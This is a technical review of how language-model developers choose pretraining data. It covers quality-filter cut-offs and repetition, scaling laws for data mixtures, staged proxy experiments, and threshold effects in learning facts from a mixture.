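A strict quality filter may leave so little text that a long training run has to repeat it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM's developers started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that their full set of filters kept about 3.8 trillion. A run as long as Beam's, at 23.8 trillion tokens, would pass over that text more than six times. The looser RefinedWeb filters keep about 13% of the pool, or 31 trillion tokens, which is enough for the same run without repetition. The choice between the two depends on whether a sixth pass over the better pages improves a model more than a first pass over the worse ones.

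### How each quality band loses its usefulness

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, proposed a formula for this choice. They rank the pool by a quality score and cut it into bands, such as the top 10% and the next 10%. For a band that never repeats, the model's error after n training examples is

y = a × n^b + d

Here d is the lowest error the model can reach, a is a constant shared by all the bands, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the band is. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. Every repeat makes the band less useful, so on pass k its exponent is

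b_k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of extra passes after which the usefulness has halved. The error after k passes is then

y_k = a × n₁^b₁ × (n₂/n₁)^b₂ × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^b_k + d

where n_j is the number of examples the model has seen by the end of pass j.

To predict the result of training on several bands of equal size, the researchers average the bands' exponents on each pass and multiply the half-life by the number of bands. A team therefore only has to train on each band separately to calculate the error for every combination.

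Suppose three bands hold 10 million examples each, with exponents of −0.18, −0.16 and −0.14 and a half-life of one pass. The table shows the error above the floor, with a = 1 and n in units of 100,000 examples.

| Examples seen | Best band only | Three best bands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.437 (1 pass) | 0.479 (a third of a pass) |
| 20 million | 0.410 (2 passes) | 0.428 (two thirds of a pass) |
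| 60 million | 0.399 (6 passes) | 0.368 (2 passes) |

Training on the best band alone gives the lowest error in the two shorter runs. In the longest run, the model learns almost nothing more from a sixth pass over that band, and two passes over all three bands give a lower error.

The evidence for the formula comes from models that link images with text, not from language models. Image-text models learn to match each image with its own caption among many others, so three bands offer nine times as many possible pairs as one. This is why the half-life grows with the number of bands, and the argument doesn't apply to ordinary text. But even with an unchanged half-life, the three bands would still give the better result in the example's longest run, at 0.380 against 0.399.

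Goyal and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained for two to ten passes on bands of about 12.8 million image-caption pairs, from a pool of 128 million. The exponent was −0.18 for the top 10% and −0.10 for the pairs ranked between 30% and 40%. After four passes, the best band was less useful than the worst of the four bands was on its first pass. The formula predicted that the top 10% would be best for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. Tests on the combined bands agreed with the predicted curves.

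They also tested a popular filter that keeps about 10% of the pairs. In a run of 128 million examples, it raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points over no filter. After about 450 million examples, or 35 passes over the filtered set, the unfiltered pool did better. A team could fit the constants with little compute and use them for a large run only if they stay the same for a pool 100 times larger, and the researchers don't know whether they do.

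### The same reversal in language models

Language models also do better with a looser filter as training gets longer. Sedova and colleagues mixed filtered pages from DCLM with unfiltered ones and measured the loss on the high-quality text used to train the filter's classifier. For the first 5 billion training tokens, a filter that kept the top 5% gave the lowest loss, but after that the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens. A team that tested these filters in a run of 3 billion tokens would therefore choose the top 5%, even though the top 10% is better for a run of 30 billion.

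Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, fitted a law for language models that, like the image-text formula, gives each quality band its own value and reduces it with repetition. They treat training as the collection of information from six bands:

information = Σ_d f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

For band d, f_d is the information per token, M_d is the number of different tokens and R_d is the number of passes. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ is a fitted rate that depends on the model's size. The loss is 3.74 × (total information)^(−0.044).

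The researchers fitted the law to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models underestimated the larger models' losses because it ignored the repetition.

In these experiments, the pool always had as many tokens as the training run, so if the top 5% of pages made up 80% of the training data, the model trained on them 16 times at every scale. Of the five mixtures the researchers tried for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the one with the lowest loss took 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of pages and 49% from the next 15%. The model therefore trained on the top 5% ten times and on the next 15% about three times. No single cut-off can produce this mixture, because a cut-off repeats every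 page it keeps equally often.

A law needs separate terms for quality and repetition to show this reversal. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, describe a whole dataset with one quality number Q, which they add to the usual formula:

L = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E

The formula was tested on text deliberately corrupted to different degrees. If two datasets supply the same number of training tokens, the formula always predicts a lower loss for the cleaner one, however many times the model has to repeat it.

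### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of removing nothing. They asked which dataset gives the lowest loss with unlimited compute, so they increased the model size and the number of passes over the data until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. Since they could not train on all of Common Crawl, they drew random subsets of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and used models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They tuned the weight decay for each model to limit the harm from repetition.

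They compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions on the smallest subset. The first three filters in the table are individual steps in building DCLM, and the last is the complete procedure.

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetitive pages removed | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
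| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM, complete | 2.1% | 14 million |

With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. This happened earlier for larger models. The lowest loss overall was 3.37, from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. After 100 billion training tokens, the 15-million-parameter model was still doing worse on the unfiltered text than on the first four filtered versions, and nothing in its loss curves suggested that they would cross.

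The complete DCLM filter left only 14 million tokens, which might have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-filtered tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and the unfiltered text still did better.

They also added worthless text, either random strings of letters or new web pages with the words in random order. The 15-million-parameter model got worse with either kind. The 330-million-parameter model came close to its normal loss with the random strings and eventually improved with the shuffled pages, even when the team added several times as many shuffled pages as there were real ones. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital", so a model can learn that the words are related.

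Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere. They prove this for a much simpler linear model, assuming the two kinds of input don't overlap. False text that looks like good text would be more harmful, because no model can tell the two apart. To check how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects and had a language model classify them. In every subject, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. The check was brief and covered subjects with rare keywords, which may attract less misinformation than politics or health.

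### Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl

A 670-million-token subset is tiny, and unfiltered text needs more training to overtake RefinedWeb as the subset grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion, so a 15-fold larger subset required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. With the 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest subset, but the fitted loss curves predict that it never would on the largest.

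Mohri and colleagues used these crossings to estimate how much compute would make unfiltered text the better choice for the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens. Some of the runs stopped before the crossing, so they extended those runs' loss curves to find it. They then drew a curve for each model size that relates pool size to the number of training tokens at the crossing.

To forecast from these curves, the researchers had to assume how a large run would divide its compute between parameters and tokens. Their first fit assumes 600 training tokens per parameter. This ratio sets the number of tokens, and so the compute, for each model size, and the curve then gives the pool size for which the crossing falls at that compute. The second fit assumes four passes over the pool instead. In both cases, they fitted a power law from pool size to compute and extended it to a pool of 240 trillion tokens.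 Both fits had an R² above 0.99 and put the crossing at about 10³⁰ operations.

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both fits use the same measured crossings. The fits also imply very different training runs. With C = 6ND, the first gives a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for roughly 42 passes over the pool, while the second gives about 170 trillion parameters and four passes.

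The prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest subset. On that subset, the 1-billion-parameter model reached the crossing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a billionth of the predicted 10³⁰. The researchers put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the predicted crossing would take about 2,000 times as much compute as those runs, and ten times as much as a forecast they cite for 2030.

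Duplicate pages could also move the crossing. A small random subset contains far fewer copies of the same page than the full pool does. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33% of the DCLM dataset built from one sample of Common Crawl and 83% of the dataset built from a sample 20 times larger. Even one pass over the full pool therefore includes a lot of repetition. Filtered text has the same problem, so it is hard to say whether duplication favours the filtered or the unfiltered data.

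The estimate applies only to standard transformers trained on RefinedWeb, without synthetic text or a planned data order. It is reasonable evidence that the best filter gets looser as compute grows relative to the supply of text, but the figure of 10³⁰ could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### The dispute over cut-offs and compute

Repetition may not be the only reason to loosen a filter. Mizrahi and colleagues, most of them at Apple, found that larger runs did better with looser filters even when no text repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), they ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks. They then trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of the text, or on all of it, and fitted scaling curves to the results. The best share to keep, as a percentage, followed

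F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

This gives about 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 22% at 10²³. The nearest cut-offs tested were 3% and 30%. The researchers suggest that larger models can learn from noisier text and benefit from its variety.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), another Apple group, did not find this pattern in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They used the more common kind of filter, a classifier trained to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. They varied the cut-off, the set of good documents, the model size and the length of training, again without repeating any text. After allowing for noise, they saw no clear trend in the best cut-off as compute increased. They note that Mizrahi and colleagues' conclusions rely on extrapolation, which they think probably explains the disagreement.

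The formula's prediction that keeping the top 30% becomes the best choice at around 10²³ operations is an extrapolation, because the models behind it used at most about 6 × 10²¹. But the change from 3% to 10% happens between 10²¹ and 10²², which is mostly within the measured range. The largest models of Nait Saada and colleagues had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 120 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, so their experiments may have stopped before the first change. They also used fewer benchmarks, so a small shift would have been harder to see than in an average of ten.

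Even if the trend is real, its size varies a lot. When Mizrahi and colleagues repeated the experiment on DCLM's web pages, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, and the best share at 10²³ operations was only 10%. A team therefore can't apply an exponent from one pool to another. The trend was also weaker when the researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer. Ten times as many tokens raised the best share by about a third, while the main formula gives a 78% increase for ten times the compute.

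Neither group tested repeated text, so their disagreement doesn't weaken the case for looser filters in long runs. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the top 10% of their main pool is 630 billion tokens, while production models often train on more than 15 trillion. A model trained for 15 trillion tokens on only the filtered text would go through it about 24 times.

The best cut-off can also depend on the metric. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filters usually raised benchmark accuracy, but often increased the loss on the documents that the filtered text was supposed to resemble. The classifier gives higher scores to pages that are unlike ordinary web text, but many good documents resemble it. Mohri and colleagues compared their datasets mainly by loss on three broad corpora, which may have helped the unfiltered text. Their results on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the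 same pattern but were much noisier.

### Choosing a cut-off at an ordinary budget

For runs far below 10³⁰ operations, the evidence favours filtering. Mizrahi and colleagues found that training on all the text took, on average, 4.7 times as much compute as training on the best-matching 10% to reach the same performance. Mohri and colleagues also expect filters to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

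A fairly strict filter can be the better choice even if the model has to repeat the remaining text many times. Fang and colleagues compared DCLM's filtered text with RefinedWeb, which is about ten times as large and contains it. They trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens, and ten passes over a small DCLM dataset beat a single pass over RefinedWeb, but only when they increased the weight decay. Doubling it raised the average score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for a single pass over ten times as much DCLM text. A team that tests a strict filter with the usual weight decay may therefore reject it too soon. Fang and colleagues expect RefinedWeb to do better when text is much scarcer than compute.

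They also replaced the cut-off with a rule that repeats the best pages most often. When they needed 138 billion training tokens from a sample of 280 billion that contained many duplicates, using up to five copies of each page, with more copies of better pages, gave an average score of 41.2, compared with 40.4 for repeating only the best pages. With trillions of tokens to choose from, the rule had no advantage. It is therefore mainly useful when good text is scarce, as in the mixture that InfoLaw recommended.

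Whichever rule a team uses, its small runs have to repeat data as many times as the target run will. Suppose the team has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and plans to train a 20-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. Its proxy models have 30 million parameters and train on 3 billion tokens. Both numbers are about 667 times smaller than the target's, so the team should shrink the pool by the same factor, applying the filters to a random sample of 15 billion tokens.

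| Cut-off | Text left in the full pool | Passes in the target run | Passes in a proxy run, full pool | Passes in a proxy run, 15-billion-token pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 billion | 20 | 0.03 | 20 |
| Top 3% | 300 billion | 6.7 | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Top 10% | 1 trillion | 2 | 0.003 | 2 |
| Top 30% | 3 trillion | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.67 |

If the proxy runs sample from the full pool, the top 1% could easily perform best, even though the target run would have to make 20 passes over it.

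Matching the number of passes over the text doesn't remove the bias from the proxy's size. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a 15-million-parameter model did worse with unfiltered text however long it trained, while a 330-million-parameter model benefited from it. Tests on a very small proxy are therefore likely to favour a filter that is too strict. The team can check for this by running the same matched test at two or three model sizes. If looser cut-offs do better relative to stricter ones as the models grow, the best cut-off for the target is probably looser than the best one at the largest proxy size.

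## Checking whether the choice holds at larger scale

A recipe that wins with small models can lose with large ones even when both losses fall smoothly with model size. Take two invented recipes with losses of

A = 2.60 + 1.00 × n^(−0.3)

B = 2.50 + 1.20 × n^(−0.3)

where n is the model size in units of 100 million parameters.

| Model size | Loss with A | Loss with B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
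| 100M | 3.600 | 3.700 | +0.100 |
| 300M | 3.319 | 3.363 | +0.044 |
| 1B | 3.101 | 3.101 | 0.000 |
| 3B | 2.960 | 2.933 | −0.028 |
| 10B | 2.851 | 2.801 | −0.050 |

B has the lower floor but starts further above it. A team that trained only 100-million-parameter models would choose A, and repeating those runs with new seeds would make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Training models of a second size would help more. The gap equals −0.10 + 0.20 × n^(−0.3), so it always decreases as n grows, and by 300 million parameters it has already shrunk by more than half. If the two exponents were different, the gap could shrink and then grow again, and the curves could cross twice.

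Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real mixtures, and so about whether a team can find the best mixture with small models and reuse it unchanged at larger scale.

### Shares that shift as training gets longer

In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared two mixtures of the seven RedPajama domains and found that the better one changed with the number of training tokens. Every model had 774 million parameters. To find a good mixture for a given number of tokens, they started from equal shares, raised and lowered the amount of each domain in separate runs, and fitted a power law to each domain's effect, which took 15 runs. They did this once with 0.3 billion tokens and once with 1.2 billion, then trained on both mixtures at both token counts. The table shows the perplexity on held-out text.

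| Mixture | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, chosen at 0.3 billion | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| Their method, chosen at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Their method, chosen at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each of their two mixtures was slightly better at the length it was chosen for. At 1.2 billion tokens, the mixture from the shorter runs was worse by 0.12 points of perplexity, or 0.004 in loss, and kept 89% of the improvement over equal shares. Zhou and colleagues saw repeated runs differ by twice that much in their own experiments, so the change in ranking could be noise. The choice of method mattered far more here. RegMix's mixture from the same short length was worse than the best one by 0.032 in loss.

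Kang and colleagues explain the drift by assuming that domain i contributes β_i × N_i^(−γ_i) to the loss, where N_i is the number of tokens from that domain. At the best mixture, one more token from any domain lowers the loss by the same amount. A domain with a small γ_i loses its value slowly as tokens accumulate, so its share grows with the length of the run. They prove that the best amounts at two lengths determine the best amounts at any greater length, because the best amount for each domain keeps growing by its own constant factor.

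Suppose the best mixture for 300 million tokens has 150 million each from Wikipedia and web pages, and the best one for 600 million has 270 million from Wikipedia and 330 million from web pages. The Wikipedia portion has grown by a factor of 1.8 and the web portion by a factor of 2.2. Multiplying by the same factors again gives 486 million and 726 million, so Wikipedia's share falls from 50% to 45% to 40%. If the same factors kept applying, its share would be about 27% in a run of 10 billion tokens.

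The fitted shares in the real experiments moved the same way. Wikipedia and scientific papers dominated the best mixtures for short runs, and the shares of C4 and Common Crawl grew as training got longer. Kang and colleagues then projected a mixture for 3 billion tokens from runs of up to 0.6 billion. A model trained on it reached a perplexity of 21.1, compared with 21.7 for both DoReMi and RegMix. Because those mixtures came from other methods, the comparison doesn't show how much the projection contributed.

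### Shares that shift as models grow

A second group of experiments changed the number of parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) studies mid-training, a late stage of pretraining in which developers switch to a smaller amount of better text. Its models use only a fraction of their parameters, called active parameters, on each token. The proxies had 12 million to 150 million active parameters, and the target had 1.2 billion out of 55 billion in total.

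They first pretrained each model on general text and then trained it on another 20 billion tokens from five domains: English, Chinese, code, mathematics, and "knowledge", which includes textbooks and academic material. At each size they compared a mixture designed by hand with ten variants, each of which raised or lowered one domain's share by 20%. They fitted the results with

L = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

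where M is the model size and s_i is the share of a hidden domain i, a device they took from Ye and colleagues. Each hidden domain has its own β_i, so its loss falls at its own rate as models grow, and the best mixture can move. In an invented case with two domains, let β be 0.30 for knowledge and 0.36 for code. If the best share of knowledge is 30% at one model size, the formula puts it at 35% for a model 100 times as large.

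According to the fitted law, larger models should train on more knowledge text and less code and mathematics. The researchers trained the target model separately on the mixture the law recommended and on mixtures from other methods. They scored each resulting model by a weighted average over seven benchmarks.

| How the mixture was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of many hand-designed recipes tried on the target | 49.6 |
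| Small models only, ignoring model size | 51.4 |
| Law of Ye and colleagues | 51.9 |
| Law of Shukor and colleagues | 52.6 |
| Capacity-aware law | 53.2 |

The mixture chosen without regard to model size improved on the hand-designed recipe by half as much as the capacity-aware law's mixture did. When the goal was mathematics, it scored 44.8, against 49.7 for the capacity-aware mixture. The methods also differ in ways unrelated to model size, so scale may not explain the whole gap. The capacity-aware law's lead over Shukor and colleagues' law is small. HumanEval, a programming test that counts for 15% of the average, has only 164 problems, and chance variation on that test alone gives the average a standard error of about 0.6 points.

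The theory behind the law gives less support than the fitted curves do to the idea that the best mixture changes with model size. Li and colleagues, like Dai and Zheng, assume that domains compete for the model's capacity. In that theory, without noise, the best shares match the domains' weights in the final score at any model size, because training on those shares divides the capacity in the way that minimises the score. The capacity-aware formula allows the best mixture to change with size partly because its derivation treats a sum that depends on the mixture as constant.

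So if the best mixture does change with model size, competition for capacity is not enough to explain it. One possible cause is that no mixture of the five domains reproduces the blend of skills in the benchmarks. Another is the noise from seeing too few examples, which is the second term in Dai and Zheng's formula. That term has the same form as the loss in AutoScale and changes with the number of tokens.

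### Mixtures that carried over

Shukor and colleagues found that mixtures chosen with small models worked well in larger ones. Besides the 7-billion-parameter language models, they tested models that learn from both text and images, using plain text, captioned images, and documents that mix the two. They fitted their laws to models with 106 to 932 million parameters and used the resulting mixtures to train models with up to 8 billion. At every size, the chosen mixtures beat equal shares, random mixtures and mixtures from earlier work.

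Even in these experiments, the best mixture seemed to change with scale. Under the joint law, which allows the optimum to depend on scale, the best mixture had more plain text for larger models and fewer mixed documents for longer runs. But models trained on the additive law's mixture, which is the same at all scales, were about as good.

The choice also changed little under a different learning rate schedule. With four domains from the Pile and a constant learning rate, the mixture chosen with the additive law had shares of 34%, 17%, 32% and 17%. When the learning rate fell gradually during training, as it usually does in large runs, the shares were 35%, 18%, 30% and 17%.

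Other tests of transfer cover smaller increases in scale. In *MixMin*, Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) chose mixtures using 1% of the compute of a 160-million-parameter run, and in most cases these mixtures also improved the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model. *MixMin* suggests that such mixtures may not depend on scale at all. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mid-training mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model did better than a hand-tuned mixture when used for a 16-billion-parameter model.

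These results show that a mixture chosen with small models can beat the usual alternatives at a larger size. They don't show that it is the best mixture at that size, since nobody repeated the search there. Both sides may therefore be right, because the best shares can change with scale while the old ones remain good. Loss changes slowly near an optimum, and in the one direct measurement, from AutoScale, keeping the old shares after a fourfold increase in tokens raised the loss by only 0.004 compared with using the new best shares.

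The settings also differ in ways that affect how far the best shares move. The AutoScale model had trained on less than half a token per parameter at 0.3 billion tokens, and only 13 tokens per parameter at 10 billion. Many developers train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, so the drift may mostly occur early in training. In the capacity-aware experiments, the models had already learned the basics from general text before the mixture changed. The goal there was benchmark accuracy, including on programming and mathematics, whereas Shukor and colleagues mostly judged their mixtures by the average loss across domains.

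Repeating data can also make a source's best share of the mixture seem to depend on scale. Zhou and colleagues found that the best share changed much less with training length once they matched the number of passes over scarce text. Repetition can't be the full explanation, because Shukor and colleagues found that the image-text optimum moved even under a scaling law that assumes unlimited fresh data. The best quality filter may also change with compute, so a team can't treat the filter as settled while checking the mixture.

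### Checking in stages

A team can guard against a reversal by testing its candidates at several sizes and dropping some at each stage. The table shows one possible plan for a target model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, with compute estimated as 6ND.

| Stage | Candidates | Model and tokens | Share of target compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 75 | 30M, 3 billion | 0.07% |
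| Medium runs | 8 | 300M, 30 billion | 0.7% |
| Final check | 3 | 1B, 100 billion | 3% |

The plan takes less than 4% of the target's compute, and most of that goes to three runs. Keeping tokens per parameter constant ensures that changes in the ranking come from scale and not from a different balance between model size and data. Scarce domains have to shrink along with the runs so that their data is repeated the same number of times.

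At each stage, the team should keep the candidates with the best scores and any others that are catching up quickly. Recipe B would lose to A at 100 million and 300 million parameters and only tie with it at 1 billion. A team that looked only at the winner would never choose B, even though the gaps of +0.100, +0.044 and 0.000 give good reason to expect it to win at 10 billion.

The direction of such a trend is easier to predict than its size. If repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.014. A straight line through the three gaps, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts that B will lead by 0.10 at 10 billion parameters, with a standard error of about 0.03. The true lead is 0.05. The line overestimates the lead because the gap changes more slowly as the models grow, and the standard error doesn't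 account for this because it reflects only the noise between runs. A useful report to the people who approve the large run would give both the variation between seeds and the range of predictions from several plausible curves.

Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025) measured how much medium-sized runs help predict the results of larger ones in *Data Mixture Optimization*. They trained 472 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on random mixtures of five SlimPajama domains, then trained a small neural network to predict each model's results from its size, mixture and number of training steps. When trained on only half of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the network predicted the other half's loss on GitHub code with an R² of 0.66. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised this to 0.95, and adding all the smaller runs as well left it unchanged. For Wikipedia, the three figures were 0.75, 0.96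 and 0.94.

The smallest runs may still be useful, because once the 700-million-parameter runs were included there was little left to improve. But the result suggests that a few runs near the target size are worth the compute they use. All the models trained for only 196 steps, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences that appear late in training.

Li, Gu and Zhang compared five ways of dividing a fixed compute budget among model sizes. Their law predicted a larger model's losses best when they used the budget on the smallest and largest proxies first and filled in the middle sizes only if compute remained. Similarly, when fitting a straight line, points far apart determine the slope more precisely than points close together. A team measuring a trend should therefore choose sizes far apart, with the largest as close to the target as its compute budget allows.

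The final check should also score each important task separately, because a single average could hide a poor result on one of them at every stage. In one collection of 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on different instruction mixtures, the mixture with the best overall average was among the worst on HumanEval.

### Letting an algorithm choose the next run

Bayesian optimization automates this staged procedure. It predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for every combination of mixture and model size, uses these predictions to choose the next run, and updates them with the result. The predictions usually come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar mixtures have similar scores and the uncertainty grows with distance from the mixtures already tried. When model size is also an input, the result of a small run can change the prediction for a large one, by an amount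 that depends on how closely results at the two sizes have agreed.

The algorithm also needs a rule for deciding which run is most worth the compute. Yen and colleagues use the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a run would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best result is 0.770 bits per byte. One mixture has a predicted score of 0.768 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and another has a predicted score of 0.771 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The expected improvements are 0.0020 and 0.0027, so the algorithm would try the second mixture first, even though its predicted score is worse. Dividing the expected improvement by the compute a run uses favours small models until further small runs are expected to bring little improvement.

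In tests by Yen and colleagues, this method found the best configuration 2.6 times faster than an algorithm that trained only models of the target size and stopped the weak ones early, and 3.3 times faster than random search. They used their neural network to simulate the results instead of training a new model for every suggested configuration, so the speedups depend on how well the network imitates real training.

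Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, used real results from models that they or others had already trained. Their algorithm chooses the run expected to give the most information, per unit of compute, about the best score a target-size model could reach. They assumed that compute is proportional to model size. On the RegMix runs, which come in three sizes up to 1 billion parameters, the algorithm identified the best available mixture using 7.73 units of compute. That is 68% less than the 24 units needed by a version limited to a single model size, and 83% less than the 45 needed by the best of the other methods when they worked directly at the target size.

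The algorithm's choices resembled the staged plan. It began almost entirely with the smallest models, then combined all sizes, and finished mostly with the largest. In a second test, which fine-tuned models to follow instructions, the algorithm was 2.2 times faster than the single-size version and 4.4 times faster than the other methods.

The fine-tuning test also shows that a team might lose little by skipping the larger sizes. When the search used only 0.5-billion-parameter models, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture scored 59.19 on average, compared with 59.35 when the search used 7-billion-parameter models. But the models had been pretrained on the same general text before the mixtures differed, and the algorithm could choose only from the 76 mixtures with results at 7 billion parameters. A search over all possible pretraining mixtures could leave more room for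 error.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish much less about these checks than about the resulting models. Zhou and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 (2024) as an example of standard industry practice, which is to compare mixtures at small scale and project the results to larger scale. Kang and colleagues list Llama 3 among the models whose developers relied on trial and error, and note that other developers reused the mixture proportions from an earlier model.

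More recent papers describe larger proxies. Li and colleagues, who developed DeMix, report that many teams now run their mixture experiments on medium-sized models with long training, which takes more compute than many research institutes can afford. *MergeMix*, for example, uses an 8-billion-parameter proxy that is half the size of its target model.

The Allen Institute for AI took the opposite approach for Olmo 3, using 30-million-parameter proxies. The larger Olmo 3 model took nearly 1,800 times as much compute as one of the 1-billion-parameter runs the researchers used to check mixtures while developing the method. By comparison, the final check in the plan above is only 100 times smaller than its target.

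## Abilities that appear only above a critical share of the data

A dataset's benefit can appear suddenly as its share of the mixture or the size of the model grows. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models learned almost none of the biographies until the share of biographies, or the number of parameters, passed a critical value, after which recall rose quickly.

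### Recall of invented biographies

The people in the biographies are invented and no web page mentions them, so a model can learn about them only from the biographies. Each biography gives details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers chose these details at random, so a model cannot infer them from anything else and has to store each one. They trained models of the Pythia design with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and measured recall, the proportion of details that a model completes correctly.

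With 70 million parameters, recall stayed close to zero at every share up to 25%, across three random seeds. With 410 million parameters and a larger set of people, recall was near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% at 40%. The bigger model did not need a smaller share, at least partly because each person appears less often at a given share when the set is larger.

Longer training did not make up for too small a share. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model trained for sixteen times as long still learned almost nothing about the people in the biographies. Increasing the number of parameters did help, and at a fixed share, models learned very few of the biographies below a critical size and most of them above it.

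Some sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers, but this one also appeared in the loss, so a smoother metric would not have revealed steady progress below the critical share. A jump also appeared on a task that requires calculation, finding the slope of the line through two points.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, describe a related experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. Pan and colleagues found a sharp threshold in how often a person has to appear in the training text for a model to learn the facts about them. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, gave correct answers only about 40% of the time for people who appeared four times. Below the threshold, models wrote grammatical profiles with the wrong details. A model can evidently learn what a biography looks like without learning the facts in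 it, so fluent output is poor evidence that a dataset is working.

### Two bodies of text, one limited capacity

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to a model's limited capacity to store information. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates of this capacity of about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that as they enlarged the dataset, the total a model memorised levelled off and it memorised less about each item.

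If all the text is of one kind, what the model learns declines gradually. A threshold can arise when two kinds of text compete for the same capacity, because the lowest average loss may come from using all the capacity on one kind. A simplified version of the argument compares how much one more bit of capacity would reduce the loss on each kind.

Let M be the model's capacity in bits and p the share of biographies in the training text. Suppose that a model using all its capacity on web text would have a web loss of

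E + A / M^α

One more bit lowers the web loss by αA / M^(α+1). Web text makes up 1 − p of the training data, so that bit lowers the average training loss by

(1 − p) × αA / M^(α+1)

This gain shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text.

The biographies have no such diminishing returns, since their details are random and one is as hard to store as another. Suppose there are N people, with T tokens of text about each. Storing one bit about a person saves one bit of loss every time that person's biography comes up, which is once in every N × T tokens of biography text. The average training loss therefore falls by

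p / (N × T)

The *critical share* p* is the one at which the two gains are equal:

p* / (1 − p*) = αA × N × T / M^(α+1)

Below the critical share, each bit of capacity lowers the average loss more if the model uses it on web text, so the best use of the capacity is to store no biographies. Longer training changes neither the gain from web text nor the gain from biographies, which fits the failure of the run that was sixteen times as long. Above the critical share, moving capacity from web text to biographies lowers the average loss until the two gains are equal or the model has stored every biography.

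Some direct evidence suggests that models of different sizes divide their capacity differently. Li and colleagues, whose capacity-aware mixing law starts from the same idea, trained small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much. These ratios should have been similar if every model had split its capacity in the same proportions and the two losses fall at similar rates. The evidence is only suggestive because the losses may not fall at similar rates.

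### How the critical share falls with model size

When the critical share p* is small, 1 − p* is close to 1, so p* is roughly proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A larger model reaches the threshold at a smaller share because it has less left to gain from web text.

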